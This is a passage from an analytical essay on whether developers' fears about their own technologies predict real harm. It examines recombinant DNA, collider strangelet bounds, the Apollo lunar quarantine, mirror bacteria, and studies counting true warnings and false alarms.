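Berg later made two statements about how strongly the biologists believed in the danger, both quoted by AI Impacts. In 2007 he said that they "overestimated the risks", but that they had no data and it was sensible to be prudent. In 2015 he said that the committee members' true feeling was that the experiments "probably had little or no risk", although nobody could say the risk was zero. The two statements fit together awkwardly, because members who saw little or no risk would not have overestimated it by much. Perhaps they thought a disaster unlikely and still put its chance too high, or perhaps Berg remembered it differently at different times.

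The 2015 statement may be unreliable because Berg was describing feelings from four decades earlier, after a long record of safe experiments. People who learn how something turned out tend to remember having expected it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Berg also spoke for the whole committee, but another member, the MIT biologist David Baltimore, recalled a stronger reaction. According to Issues in Science and Technology, he remembered that for certain experiments "we didn't want to see them done at all". His account is also a recollection, and it concerns only a limited set of experiments.

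The biologists' actions at the time are better evidence. They gave up months of work in a competitive field, which people seldom do over a danger they think imaginary. But a careful scientist might do the same for a one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic, so the pause does not show that they expected one. The fairest entry is that they believed, with some uncertainty, that there was a small chance of serious harm. MIT's archives have interviews that historians recorded with participants in the second half of the 1970s. For a more exact answer, those interviews are a better place to start than anything said in 2007 or 2015.

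### Heavy-ion colliders

Heavy-ion colliders accelerate the nuclei of heavy atoms, such as gold or lead, almost to the speed of light and smash them together. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start one called the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a law professor's account of the controversy, traces the public alarm to the letters page of *Scientific American*, where a reader named Walter Wagner worried that RHIC might make black holes. Frank Wilczek, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, replied in the July 1999 issue that this was not credible. He added that it was "speculative but quite respectable" to think collisions might make strangelets. He thought a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but newspapers took up the story.

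A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains many strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb one nucleus after another, and might keep growing until it had turned the whole Earth into a dense ball about 100 metres in radius.

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. The revised version of their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues), argues mainly from theory. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable, small lumps of it (strangelets) to last long enough, those lumps to be negatively charged, and a collision to be able to make them. The physicists thought each of these unlikely. A collision at RHIC is far hotter than a strangelet could easily survive, so making one would be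 like producing an ice cube in a furnace.

#### How the upper bounds work

The review also used evidence from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Some are heavy nuclei that hit the Moon with as much energy as a collider can provide. The Moon has survived, so such collisions cannot be very likely to start a runaway reaction.

Jaffe and colleagues turned this into a calculation. Iron nuclei have hit iron on the Moon about 10²⁸ times at the energy of an older Brookhaven machine, the AGS. A strangelet made that way would be moving fast, and they assumed that only about one in a million would come to rest without breaking up. If p is the chance that a single collision makes a dangerous strangelet, about 10²² × p of them should have come to rest in the Moon. Since the Moon survives, that number cannot be much above one, so p is at most about 10⁻²². RHIC was to produce 2 × 10¹¹ collisions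 in ten years, so the chance of it making a dangerous strangelet in that time is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

The answer depends on which natural collisions count as similar enough to RHIC's. Jaffe and colleagues worked out four versions.

| Collisions assumed able to make a dangerous strangelet | Number on the Moon so far | Upper bound for ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at AGS energy | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ (1 in 50 billion) |
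| Iron on iron, at RHIC energy | 2 × 10²² | 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) |
| Gold on iron, at AGS energy | 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 500,000) |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 (no limit at all) |

In the table, "gold" means any nucleus about as heavy as gold or heavier. Jaffe and colleagues gave the first row the most weight, because they thought that lower energies were more likely to produce strangelets and that iron was a good enough substitute for gold. They accepted that under worst-case assumptions there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit", and relied on theory to rule out the danger. AI Impacts writes out 10⁻⁵ as one in ten thousand, which is ten times too high.

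Three theorists connected with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, tried to close a gap in the lunar argument. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, pointed out that a strangelet made on the Moon would be moving so fast that it would probably shatter, whereas RHIC could make one almost at rest. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide in space, nearly head-on and at nearly equal speeds. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift in the gas between the stars and end up inside new stars, which they would destroy in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, from which they calculated that p is below 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC would make 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so they concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Over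 RHIC's planned ten years, the bound comes to 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million.

Jaffe and colleagues answered that this argument also had a gap. A strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second but much less than millions of years could do damage at RHIC and yet decay in space before any star formed around it. Dar and colleagues found that their method gave much weaker assurance about CERN's planned heavy-ion experiment. The experiment's energy would be about thirty times higher, which reduced the safety margin by a factor of about 53,000. By the arithmetic used for RHIC, the ten-year bound would be about one in a thousand. Dar and colleagues advised CERN to improve the limits or rely more on theory.

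#### Kent's objection

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, agreed that the theoretical arguments were generally regarded as convincing. But in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he objected to the claim that the bounds were reassuring by themselves. He argued that if a bound is to stand alone, people should ask whether they would go ahead knowing that the true risk was as high as the bound allows.

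With six billion people alive, a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸ corresponds to 120 expected deaths, and 10⁻⁵, the weakest bound that gave any limit, to 60,000. Kent thought it clear that no government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Since people generally treat one large disaster as at least as bad as the same expected number of separate deaths, he concluded that the bounds were too weak to serve as the whole case.

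Kent then asked what an adequate bound would be. British guidelines on nuclear waste required operators to keep reducing the risk until it was below one in a million per year, for events that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Scaling that from about five deaths to the whole population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Counting the loss of future generations, at roughly 10¹⁷ lives, lowers the limit to about 10⁻²². Kent presented this last figure as open to dispute. It is the weakest step in his argument because it depends on guesses about the next billion years and on how much future people should count.

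The lunar bounds are the levels of risk at which the Moon should have received one dangerous strangelet on average. At that level it would still have had a 37% chance of receiving none, so its survival is weak evidence against a risk as high as the bound. Kent noted that a stricter standard of proof would give a weaker bound. Requiring 95% confidence would raise each bound about threefold.

The first version of the paper by Jaffe and colleagues gave bounds ten times higher and described two of them, including one of 10⁻⁴, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew that phrase after Kent's criticism and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and he reported that Brookhaven's website still directed readers to it in April 2003. Alvaro De Rújula,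 one of the CERN theorists, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

Others replied that Kent had counted the experiment's costs and left out its benefits. He accepted that knowledge has value, but answered that the physicists had called the risk negligible, and benefits can make a risk worth taking without making it negligible. Johnson reports that the American judge Richard Posner weighed the costs and benefits in a 2004 book and concluded that RHIC was probably not worth the risk. Some people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN suggested comparing the risk with that of a large asteroid impact, which might cause human extinction with a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per year. Kent doubted that an unavoidable natural risk justifies imposing an avoidable one on other people.

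Kent seems right on the narrow point that a weak bound on the risk of total disaster gives little reassurance, since a bound is the largest risk that the evidence doesn't rule out. He also insisted that a bound is not an estimate, and that the true risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct. People who cite the episode often miss this. AI Impacts, for example, lists 2 × 10⁻⁸ as a risk that CERN scientists considered acceptable. Dar and colleagues called their figure a "safe and stringent upper bound", which shows how much reassurance satisfied them. It does not show that they believed the chance of destroying the Earth was one in 50 million, or that they would have accepted a known risk of that size.

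#### The 2008 review and what the physicists believed

RHIC started in 2000 and caused no catastrophe. CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) raised the question again, this time mainly about black holes. CERN's management commissioned a review from five physicists, four of whom worked in its own theory division. They calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy had hit the Earth since it formed. Each of the LHC's two main detectors expected about 10¹⁷ proton collisions, so the equivalent of the whole programme had already happened about a hundred thousand times on Earth and about a billion times on the Sun.

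Again, black holes made by cosmic rays would fly through the Earth, while some made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues answered that electrically charged black holes made by cosmic rays would still stop inside the Earth or the Sun. Neutral ones would stop in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are extremely dense and would not have lasted as long as astronomers observe if such black holes were dangerous. On strangelets, they now had RHIC's own measurements, which matched a theory that treats the collision as a very hot furnace. Under that theory, strangelets would be even less likely at the LHC's higher energies. These measurements are evidence that the strangelet scare was a false alarm, independent of the fact that everybody survived.

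Both reviews came from people with a stake in the answer, so they are imperfect evidence of what those people privately believed. Johnson quotes a CERN physicist who said that most of the laboratory's member governments were "desperately waiting" for a chance to close it. He also reports that Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist, discussed the matter privately with colleagues and complained that many of them were more concerned with public relations than with objectivity. Calogero did not say that any of them thought the danger was real.

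According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists also replaced their earlier arguments for safety as developments in theory undermined them. That should lower an outsider's confidence in any one of the arguments, but it does not suggest that the physicists doubted the conclusion. The same article reports that Ellis told a magazine in 2010 that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were a "foregone conclusion". A critic can take the remark as proof of bias, but it is also evidence that Ellis had never believed in the danger.

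### The four cases side by side

| Question | Cigarettes | Leaded gasoline | Recombinant DNA | Heavy-ion colliders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who believed, and how strongly? | Most company scientists, strongly; their leaders had the evidence | The makers, strongly, about the factory liquid; outsiders about the exhaust | The researchers, probably as a small chance | A few outsiders; the physicists in charge thought it negligible |
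| When? | After decades of sales | Before the first sale | Before most of the work | Shortly before the machines started |
| What did the makers do? | Kept selling and disputed the evidence | Kept selling, apart from a pause of about a year | Paused, then worked under rules | Commissioned reviews and went ahead |
| How did it end? | About 100 million deaths in the twentieth century | Deaths among workers, then widespread harm from exhaust | No known harm; tests found the original fear unfounded | No harm; later measurements made the danger look even less likely |
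| How does anyone know what they believed? | Internal papers, through leaks and lawsuits | Letters from 1922 and the record of the 1925 conference | The 1974 letter, the pause and later recollections | Reviews by interested physicists, and their remarks |

In both false alarms, the people who could have stopped the work thought a disaster unlikely or impossible, and they dealt with the question before most of the work took place. In both harms, the makers had evidence or warnings and kept the product on sale for decades. The harms and the false alarms therefore differ in timing as well as in belief, the difference shown in the earlier table, and comparing them can't separate the two.

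Cigarettes are the only one of the four cases in which people inside the industry strongly believed in the danger that did the most harm. None of the four involves makers who believed in a danger, went on as before and turned out to be wrong about the danger, so that cell in the earlier table remains empty.

Other rules sort the four cases just as well. One is that a danger is real if it has already hurt somebody. Doctors had counted lung cancer patients before the Plaza Hotel meeting, and the Bayway workers died before the 1925 conference, but nobody had fallen ill from recombinant DNA or a strangelet. Another is that a danger is real if a company profits from the product, since universities and public laboratories did most of the work in the two false alarms. All these rules give the same answers for the past cases, but they can give different answers for a new one. If the makers of a technology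 strongly believe it could cause a disaster and it has not yet hurt anybody, the rule based on belief predicts a real danger and the rule based on injuries predicts a false alarm. The four cases give no reason to prefer either prediction.

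## Why some cases are forgotten, and how to find them

There may be few makers who feared a danger, carried on anyway and turned out to be wrong about the danger. But they would be hard to find even if there were many, because people learn about old cases mainly from court files, news reports and lists compiled to make a point, which all tend to leave such makers out.

### Lawsuits open the files of companies that did harm

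The public knows what cigarette makers thought in private because smokers fell ill and states sued. Brown & Williamson's papers leaked in 1994. In *Tobacco documents*, Glantz (2021) recalls that the company released about 4,000 more pages to counter the leaked ones, but they filled in gaps and made the story more damning. The company also sued to make the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) remove the leaked papers from its library. It lost, and according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library, the California Supreme Court rejected its appeal.

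Minnesota's lawsuit produced far more. When the state settled with the companies in 1998, its attorney general broke with precedent by insisting that they release millions of pages the state had obtained during the case. The companies also had to keep public depositories open in Minneapolis and Guildford, England, for ten years. UCSF set up its digital archive for the papers in 2002. In 2025 the UCSF Industry Documents Library put the tobacco collection at 14 million documents. In 2026 the Wikipedia article *Truth Tobacco Industry Documents* put it at more than 19 million, including papers from settlements with the e-cigarette maker Juul.

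The library has since added papers from the opioid, drug, chemical, food and fossil fuel industries, all of which critics accuse of doing harm. No comparable archive covers companies whose managers worried about a product that proved harmless, since nobody had a reason to sue them. Anyone who looks up companies' private worries will therefore find that harm nearly always followed, which makes such worries look like a better predictor of harm than they are.

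Courts sometimes open a company's files over a false alarm. In the 1990s thousands of women sued Dow Corning, which made silicone breast implants, and the company went bankrupt. Many of the women believed the implants had caused diseases of the whole body. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, found no convincing evidence of this, although ruptures and other local problems were common. The company's files are one of the few places to look for managers who worried about a danger that did not exist.

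Public bodies also keep records whether or not harm follows. NASA, for example, has transferred more than 8,600 cubic feet of papers to the National Archives in Texas. As a result, historians can document false alarms best in government work and harms best in private companies. That may be one reason the well-known false alarms come from universities and public laboratories, so the profit motive may not explain the difference.

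### Vivid cases and dull ones

Some well-documented cases go uncited because they are dull. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how often Americans died of each of 41 causes. The participants seemed to overestimate sensational causes, such as homicide and tornadoes, and underestimate quiet ones, such as diabetes and asthma. The researchers traced this to how often people hear of a cause of death and how easily they remember or imagine it. Telling participants to avoid these influences did not help. Newspapers had a similar skew, reporting homicide 9.6 times as often as suicide even though it killed 23% fewer people.

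The finding that newspapers give dramatic causes of death too much coverage has held up better than the finding that people overestimate those causes. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) analysed the original data along with later data from Germany and Switzerland. The media overreported dramatic causes in all three sets, but people overestimated them only in the original one. Together, the data favoured no bias in people's estimates by about seven to one. Participants' estimates instead followed the deaths they could recall among people they knew.

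That correction probably does not help much with historical technologies. Few people know anyone who once ran an alarming laboratory, so a writer looking for examples depends on published accounts, which are known to favour dramatic cases, whether or not they involved harm. The fear that a black hole would swallow the Earth makes a memorable story although nobody died, while a solvent that slowly damaged factory workers' nerves does not. Neither study compared harms with false alarms, so neither supports the claim that people remember disasters and forget needless fears.

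### Abandoned work and partisan lists

When people abandon work out of fear, they seldom find out whether the fear was justified. Such cases are also easy to miss, because scientists rarely write up experiments they decided against.

Leaving out the cases where people stopped makes it seem that believers never stop. It can also distort the base rate of fears coming true, depending on why people stop. If they stop mainly when the evidence of danger is strongest, the remaining cases understate that rate. The effect may be small if they stop mainly when they have little to lose by stopping.

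Campaigners also skew the record through the cases they choose. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997) covers 27 scares in its 2004 edition, from cranberries in 1959 to farmed salmon in 2003. The Council picked scares that had drawn wide attention and had reached "closure in terms of public and regulatory response". It left out breast implants because that case was still unresolved.

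This rule has two faults. The public and regulators can lose interest in a danger before scientists have settled whether it is real, so closure doesn't prove that a fear was unfounded. The rule also leaves out alarms that proved justified, as any list of needless fears does. It therefore makes companies look better than they should, while published lists of ignored warnings that came true make them look worse than they should.

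### A search procedure

To find the missing cases, a researcher has to search for warnings rather than outcomes. The table lists the steps, the usual mistake at each one, and how a reader can spot it.

| Step | What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a source that recorded warnings when people made them | The source covers only one kind of work, or somebody compiled it afterwards | Nearly all the cases come from one field or type of institution, or all of them are already famous |
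| Fix the period and the inclusion rule before looking at outcomes | The researcher bends the rule to keep a favourite case or lose an awkward one | An exception fits only one case, or the result changes when the period shifts by a few years |
| Include abandoned work | Nobody looks for projects that produced nothing | No case on the list ends with the makers stopping |
| Have two people classify each case | Both know the ending, or both share the researcher's view | They agree on almost everything, including cases that historians dispute |
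| Report exclusions | The researcher publishes only the final list | The number of cases found and the number counted differ without explanation |

Useful sources include reports of scientific academies, minutes of legislative hearings and the letters pages of scientific journals. Each has gaps, so it is better to use two or three sources with different gaps. For example, reports and letters from the US National Academy of Sciences would show the fear of recombinant DNA, but not an engineer's private worry about a product. Searching from memory works badly. AI Impacts listed five cases of scientists who wondered whether their research might end the world, the few relevant examples it could find. Readers' comments under the article soon suggested more, including NASA's quarantine of astronauts and the biologist Jennifer Doudna's alarm about human gene editing.

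Pachur's search for studies to re-analyse is a good model to follow. He started with all 816 articles that had cited the 1978 study by April 2023, and also asked a society of researchers for unpublished data. He required a study to cover at least 20 of the 41 causes of death. He named the articles he considered and rejected. Four covered too few causes, and one asked people about their own risk of dying. Anyone who disagrees with those decisions can add the studies back and see how the results change.

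Pachur sorted the causes of death into dramatic and undramatic by himself, using statements in the original papers, but he checked his sorting against ratings from 250 other people. Historical cases need a second person to classify them even more, because who believed what is often disputed. Where possible, people judging what the makers believed should see only documents from before the outcome, since knowing the outcome distorts their judgement. This is hardly possible for cigarettes, but it can work for obscure cases.

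The researcher should also report how often the two classifiers agreed, after allowing for chance. Two people who each label a random 90% of cases as false alarms will agree on 82% of cases on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible. If the two classifiers agreed on 91% of cases, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, which is only halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

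A search like this would find the wartime physicists who asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and the virologists who made H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. It would also find three cases that rarely appear in arguments about AI.

### The quarantine of the Apollo astronauts

In February 1960 the Space Science Board of the National Academy of Sciences warned that samples from the Moon might contaminate the Earth with living organisms. In 1962 it wrote that such contamination could be a disaster "of enormous significance to mankind" and recommended a quarantine. The astronomer Carl Sagan gave a similar warning that year. According to *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter 2001), NASA paid little attention until a senator asked about it in 1963 and other federal agencies demanded a say. NASA then built a special laboratory in Houston, for which Congress approved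 $8.1 million.

The researcher first has to work out whether the makers believed in the danger. In March 1966 George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight office, told Congress that the chance of bringing back anything deadly was one in a hundred million. At a later hearing that year he said one in a billion, and Carter does not explain the change. NASA's deputy administrator thought the probability very low but said the agency must not take any risks. Christopher Kraft, who directed flights from mission control, later blamed the programme on "a few scientists crying wolf".

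NASA's conduct also suggests that it believed only weakly in the danger. The Public Health Service wanted the capsule to stay sealed until it reached the laboratory, but engineers refused to risk the crew's lives by hoisting them aboard a ship inside it. In the rehearsals of March 1969, every laboratory had a break in containment. The head of the committee overseeing the quarantine refused to certify the building and listed 22 changes that NASA had to make first. NASA later certified the changes itself, and an official signed the last certificate less than 24 hours before Apollo 11 splashed down that July. But it is reasonable to give a likely accident priority over a one-in-a-hundred-million plague, so a second classifier might say that NASA believed in the danger but thought it tiny. Both classifiers would record that NASA went ahead, with precautions.

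The outcome is easier to classify. The laboratory found no harmful organisms in the lunar samples, and NASA dropped the quarantine after Apollo 14, so this was a false alarm. It would be wrong to call it an averted harm just because NASA quarantined the astronauts and no plague followed. Even apart from the clean samples, the quarantine leaked. The astronauts found seawater inside the suits that were supposed to seal them in. Degroot's *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?* (2023) examines these failures, and Scoles's *Cosmic luck* reports that 24 workers were in contact with lunar material that the laboratory should have kept from them. Degroot concluded that the quarantine looked like a success "only because it was not needed".

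The verdict covers only the Moon. The Apollo samples don't settle whether material from Mars would be safe, and Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs* reports that campaigners called again in 2026 for a quarantine laboratory for future samples.

### Radio messages to extraterrestrials

Most astronomers who search for extraterrestrial intelligence only listen for signals. Around 2005 some of them became keen on sending messages, and others objected that a powerful signal might attract a hostile civilisation. AI Impacts describes the dispute that followed. An article in *Nature* in 2006 called the risks small but worth taking seriously. The novelist David Brin and others asked for a conference, and Brin complained that the rest of the field mostly ignored them. In 2007 a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted a principle that a body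 broadly representing humanity should decide whether to send messages, but the Academy never adopted it. In 2015, 28 scientists and business leaders, including Elon Musk, called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more messages.

The senders answered that a civilisation able to do harm could probably detect ordinary radio signals from Earth anyway. They seem not to have believed in the danger, so the case is excluded if the makers must have believed in it, but included under a looser rule that counts warnings from colleagues in the same field. The choice of period also matters, because a search that starts in 2005 misses the message that astronomers sent from the Arecibo radio telescope in 1974, which Martin Ryle, Britain's Astronomer Royal, protested against.

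The outcome will remain undecided for a long time. A reply from a star 50 light years away would arrive at least a century after the message was sent. Recording this case as a false alarm because nothing has happened yet would repeat the error of ending a history too early, and a list of only settled cases would omit it.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms. Living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but chemists already make individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body is slow to break them down.

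In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, and published a 299-page technical report explaining why. Immune defences, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, depend on recognising molecules by their shape, so they might fail against bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. The group thought the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least a decade away. Several members had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

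The researchers who gave up trying to create mirror life are a rare example of makers who believed in a danger and stopped. They put their belief in writing before anyone could know the outcome, so hindsight has not influenced it. But they gave up less than biologists did in pausing recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, because mirror life was a distant ambition and they can still work with mirror molecules that do not reproduce. Their decision is therefore weaker evidence of how strongly they believed in the danger.

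Support has grown since. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) recalls that John Glass, a synthetic biologist, told *Nature* in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report from kz24.news, says that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers also issued a warning in 2026 and that specialists met in Singapore that September to discuss the problem. It also mentions a doubt raised by British government advisers, that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also make it harder for the bacterium to infect cells.

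Some laboratories still say they aim to build a mirror cell, according to a 2026 report from RAND, an American research institute, cited in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. Others might try because they doubt the danger or want a weapon. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, also for RAND, thinks scientists might be able to make mirror life in 10 to 30 years.

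The case is still undecided, and it will be harder to settle than the fear about recombinant DNA. Biologists could test that fear on a few mice with a weakened laboratory bacterium. They can test parts of the mirror argument with molecules that do not reproduce, for example by checking whether immune proteins recognise them. But RAND's report warns that containment might be impossible once the first mirror organism exists, and a complete test would require creating one, which the 38 scientists want to prevent.

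## What studies of whole lists of warnings found

Three groups of researchers have examined long lists of alarms or risks instead of choosing famous examples. None carried out the full search described above, and none was studying developers who feared their own work. But their results show what can be learned from counting cases, and how much the answer depends on who compiled the list.

### Mazur's 31 health warnings

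In the 1970s Edward Lawless and his team collected more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology had alarmed part of the public. They studied 45 in detail, and Lawless published a book on them in 1977. In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), Allan Mazur took 31 of these cases, from 1948 to 1971, and asked whether each warning had been right and whether anyone could have told at the time. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004), a notice for a talk by Mazur, lists asbestos, mercury pollution and thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects, among the cases.

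Mazur chose old cases because scientists had changed their minds about many of them since 1977. He judged each warning against about thirty years of later research. He knew that some readers would think judging warnings this way was impossible, since opponents of a technology rate its risks higher than its supporters do, and experts can disagree in good faith. But he argued that scientists reach agreement about many alleged hazards given enough time. For example, they now broadly agree that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer.

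By this standard, 18 of the 31 warnings were valid. The clearest sign of a valid warning was its source. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution proved true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen campaigners. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book in *Resources*, warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared alone than if the news was already full of other health threats.

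The amount and style of news coverage had no relation to whether a warning was valid. Warnings that journalists or their sources had worked hard to promote were as likely to be valid as the rest. Readers therefore can't judge a warning's validity by how exaggerated or widespread its coverage is.

These signs only shift the odds. The warning about the pesticide DDT fits neither rule, though DDT's harm to wildlife is well established. Rachel Carson, who made the warning famous in *Silent Spring*, wrote as a journalist and a citizen, and her readers remembered recent alarms over thalidomide and cranberries that might carry traces of a weedkiller.

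Mazur's figures have several limits. Lawless's team meant its 45 cases to be representative but did not choose them by a strict rule, so the share of valid warnings among the 200 or more episodes could be quite different. The team also left out workplace hazards, routine accidents and almost everything related to government security. The list includes only warnings that reached the popular press, so it omits, for example, concerns that an engineer shared only with a colleague.

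The finding about scientists may also be partly circular. Mazur used later scientific opinion to decide which warnings were true, and scientists may be more likely to accept a warning that starts in mainstream science than an equally sound one from a campaigner. He also almost certainly knew who had raised each alarm when he judged it. He sorted the warnings into only two groups, and neither fits a danger that precautions prevented or one that scientists still dispute.

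### Eighty-eight alleged cases of needless regulation

The next study grew out of a dispute about the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities should act against a serious possible danger before scientists have proved it. Critics say this leads governments to regulate trivial or imaginary risks. In 2001 the European Environment Agency (EEA) published the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case histories in support of precaution. Every case involved a warning that nobody had acted on.

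The editors had noticed that none of their cases was a precaution that turned out to be unnecessary, so they invited industry representatives to send examples. They received none that they found suitable. This is weak evidence that such examples are rare, because the result depends on whom the editors asked and what they thought suitable. A company also has little reason to record a precaution it did not need.

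Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, looked for the missing cases. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation, most of them from a handful of authors. The second EEA volume, in 2013, included an updated account by Hansen and Tickner, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

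They then classed a case as a "regulatory false positive", meaning a false alarm that led to regulation, if it met two conditions. Regulators must have suspected a risk and taken measures against it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Later evidence must also give at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. They took the phrase "high confidence" from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which used it for confidence of 67% to 95%.

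To judge the evidence, Hansen and Tickner looked first at reports by international expert panels, then at reports by national bodies, and last at individual journal articles. If panels disagreed, Hansen and Tickner rejected the claim that the regulation had been unnecessary, unless most scientists in the field accepted an explanation for the disagreement. The table gives counts of the cases in their full list.

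| Category | Cases | What puts a case in it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | The hazard existed and people or nature were exposed to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Somebody raised an alarm, but regulators took no measures | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
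| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | The critics disproved one danger and ignored another from the same source | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Acting against one danger could create another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Regulators acted, and later evidence gives high confidence that the suspected risk was absent | Saccharin |

Acid rain is an example of a warning about a real risk. Two books from the 1990s said that it posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or health. A federal research programme reported in 1996 that most forests showed no known damage, but that acid had harmed some sensitive ones, especially high-elevation spruce and fir in the eastern United States.

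Most expert reviews had found no likely hazard from using mobile phones for less than ten years, but too little was known about longer use, so Hansen and Tickner treated the case as undecided. Such entries need revisiting as new evidence appears. Reviewers working for the World Health Organization concluded in 2024 that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer, so someone repeating the exercise today might reclassify this case.

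The fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism began with a 1998 study of 12 children, but large studies later found no link. Some British parents refused the vaccine, but health agencies kept recommending it, so no regulation followed and the case fell outside the definition.

Hansen and Tickner put nuclear power under "too narrow a definition of risk" because critics who said that Americans had needlessly stopped ordering reactors were counting only some of the dangers. They replied that these critics had ignored radioactive waste and overlooked cost, which was already causing electricity companies to postpone reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They add in a footnote that the case could equally be an unregulated alarm, because no law stopped reactors from being built. Since a case can fit more than one category, the exact number in each depends on judgement.

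Nitrites preserve bacon and ham and prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can turn into nitrosamines, which cause cancer. Banning nitrites would have reduced the cancer risk but increased the risk of botulism. American regulators instead required bacon producers to use less nitrite and add a compound that stops nitrosamines from forming. Within a year of close monitoring, nearly all bacon had no confirmable level of nitrosamines.

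#### The four that met the definition

In 1977 the United States required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin because it had caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that it did so through a mechanism that does not operate in humans. Regulators also delayed the irradiation of food, which kills bacteria and insects. In 1968 they withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and years passed before they approved more uses. Many expert reviews have since found irradiated food safe to eat. Hansen and Tickner applied this finding only to consumers, because they found no similar evidence about workers' safety.

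The third case was Southern corn leaf blight, a disease that had badly damaged the American maize crop. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in case the blight returned.

The last was swine flu. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and every new strain until then had led to a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the advisory committee never properly discussed this. About 40 million of 200 million Americans received the vaccine before the government suspended the programme. By mid-December, doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and six deaths.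 The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere that winter.

#### Why four is not a count of false alarms

The definition covers only alarms that led to regulation, so the fear about the MMR vaccine is not among the four, although almost anyone would call it a false alarm. Most of the cases that people cite against AI warnings would not qualify either. For example, no regulator restricted a particle collider because of strangelets.

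The 11 unregulated alarms also cannot all be counted as false alarms alongside the four, because that category is based only on how regulators responded and mixes real dangers with imaginary ones. One of the 11 is the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women and bankrupted its maker.

Regulation also filters warnings. Hansen and Tickner point out that courts, cost-benefit rules and slow procedures make it hard for American and European agencies to act on thin evidence. If so, warnings that lead to regulation should be better founded than those that don't, and a low number of needless regulations would be weak evidence about warnings in general.

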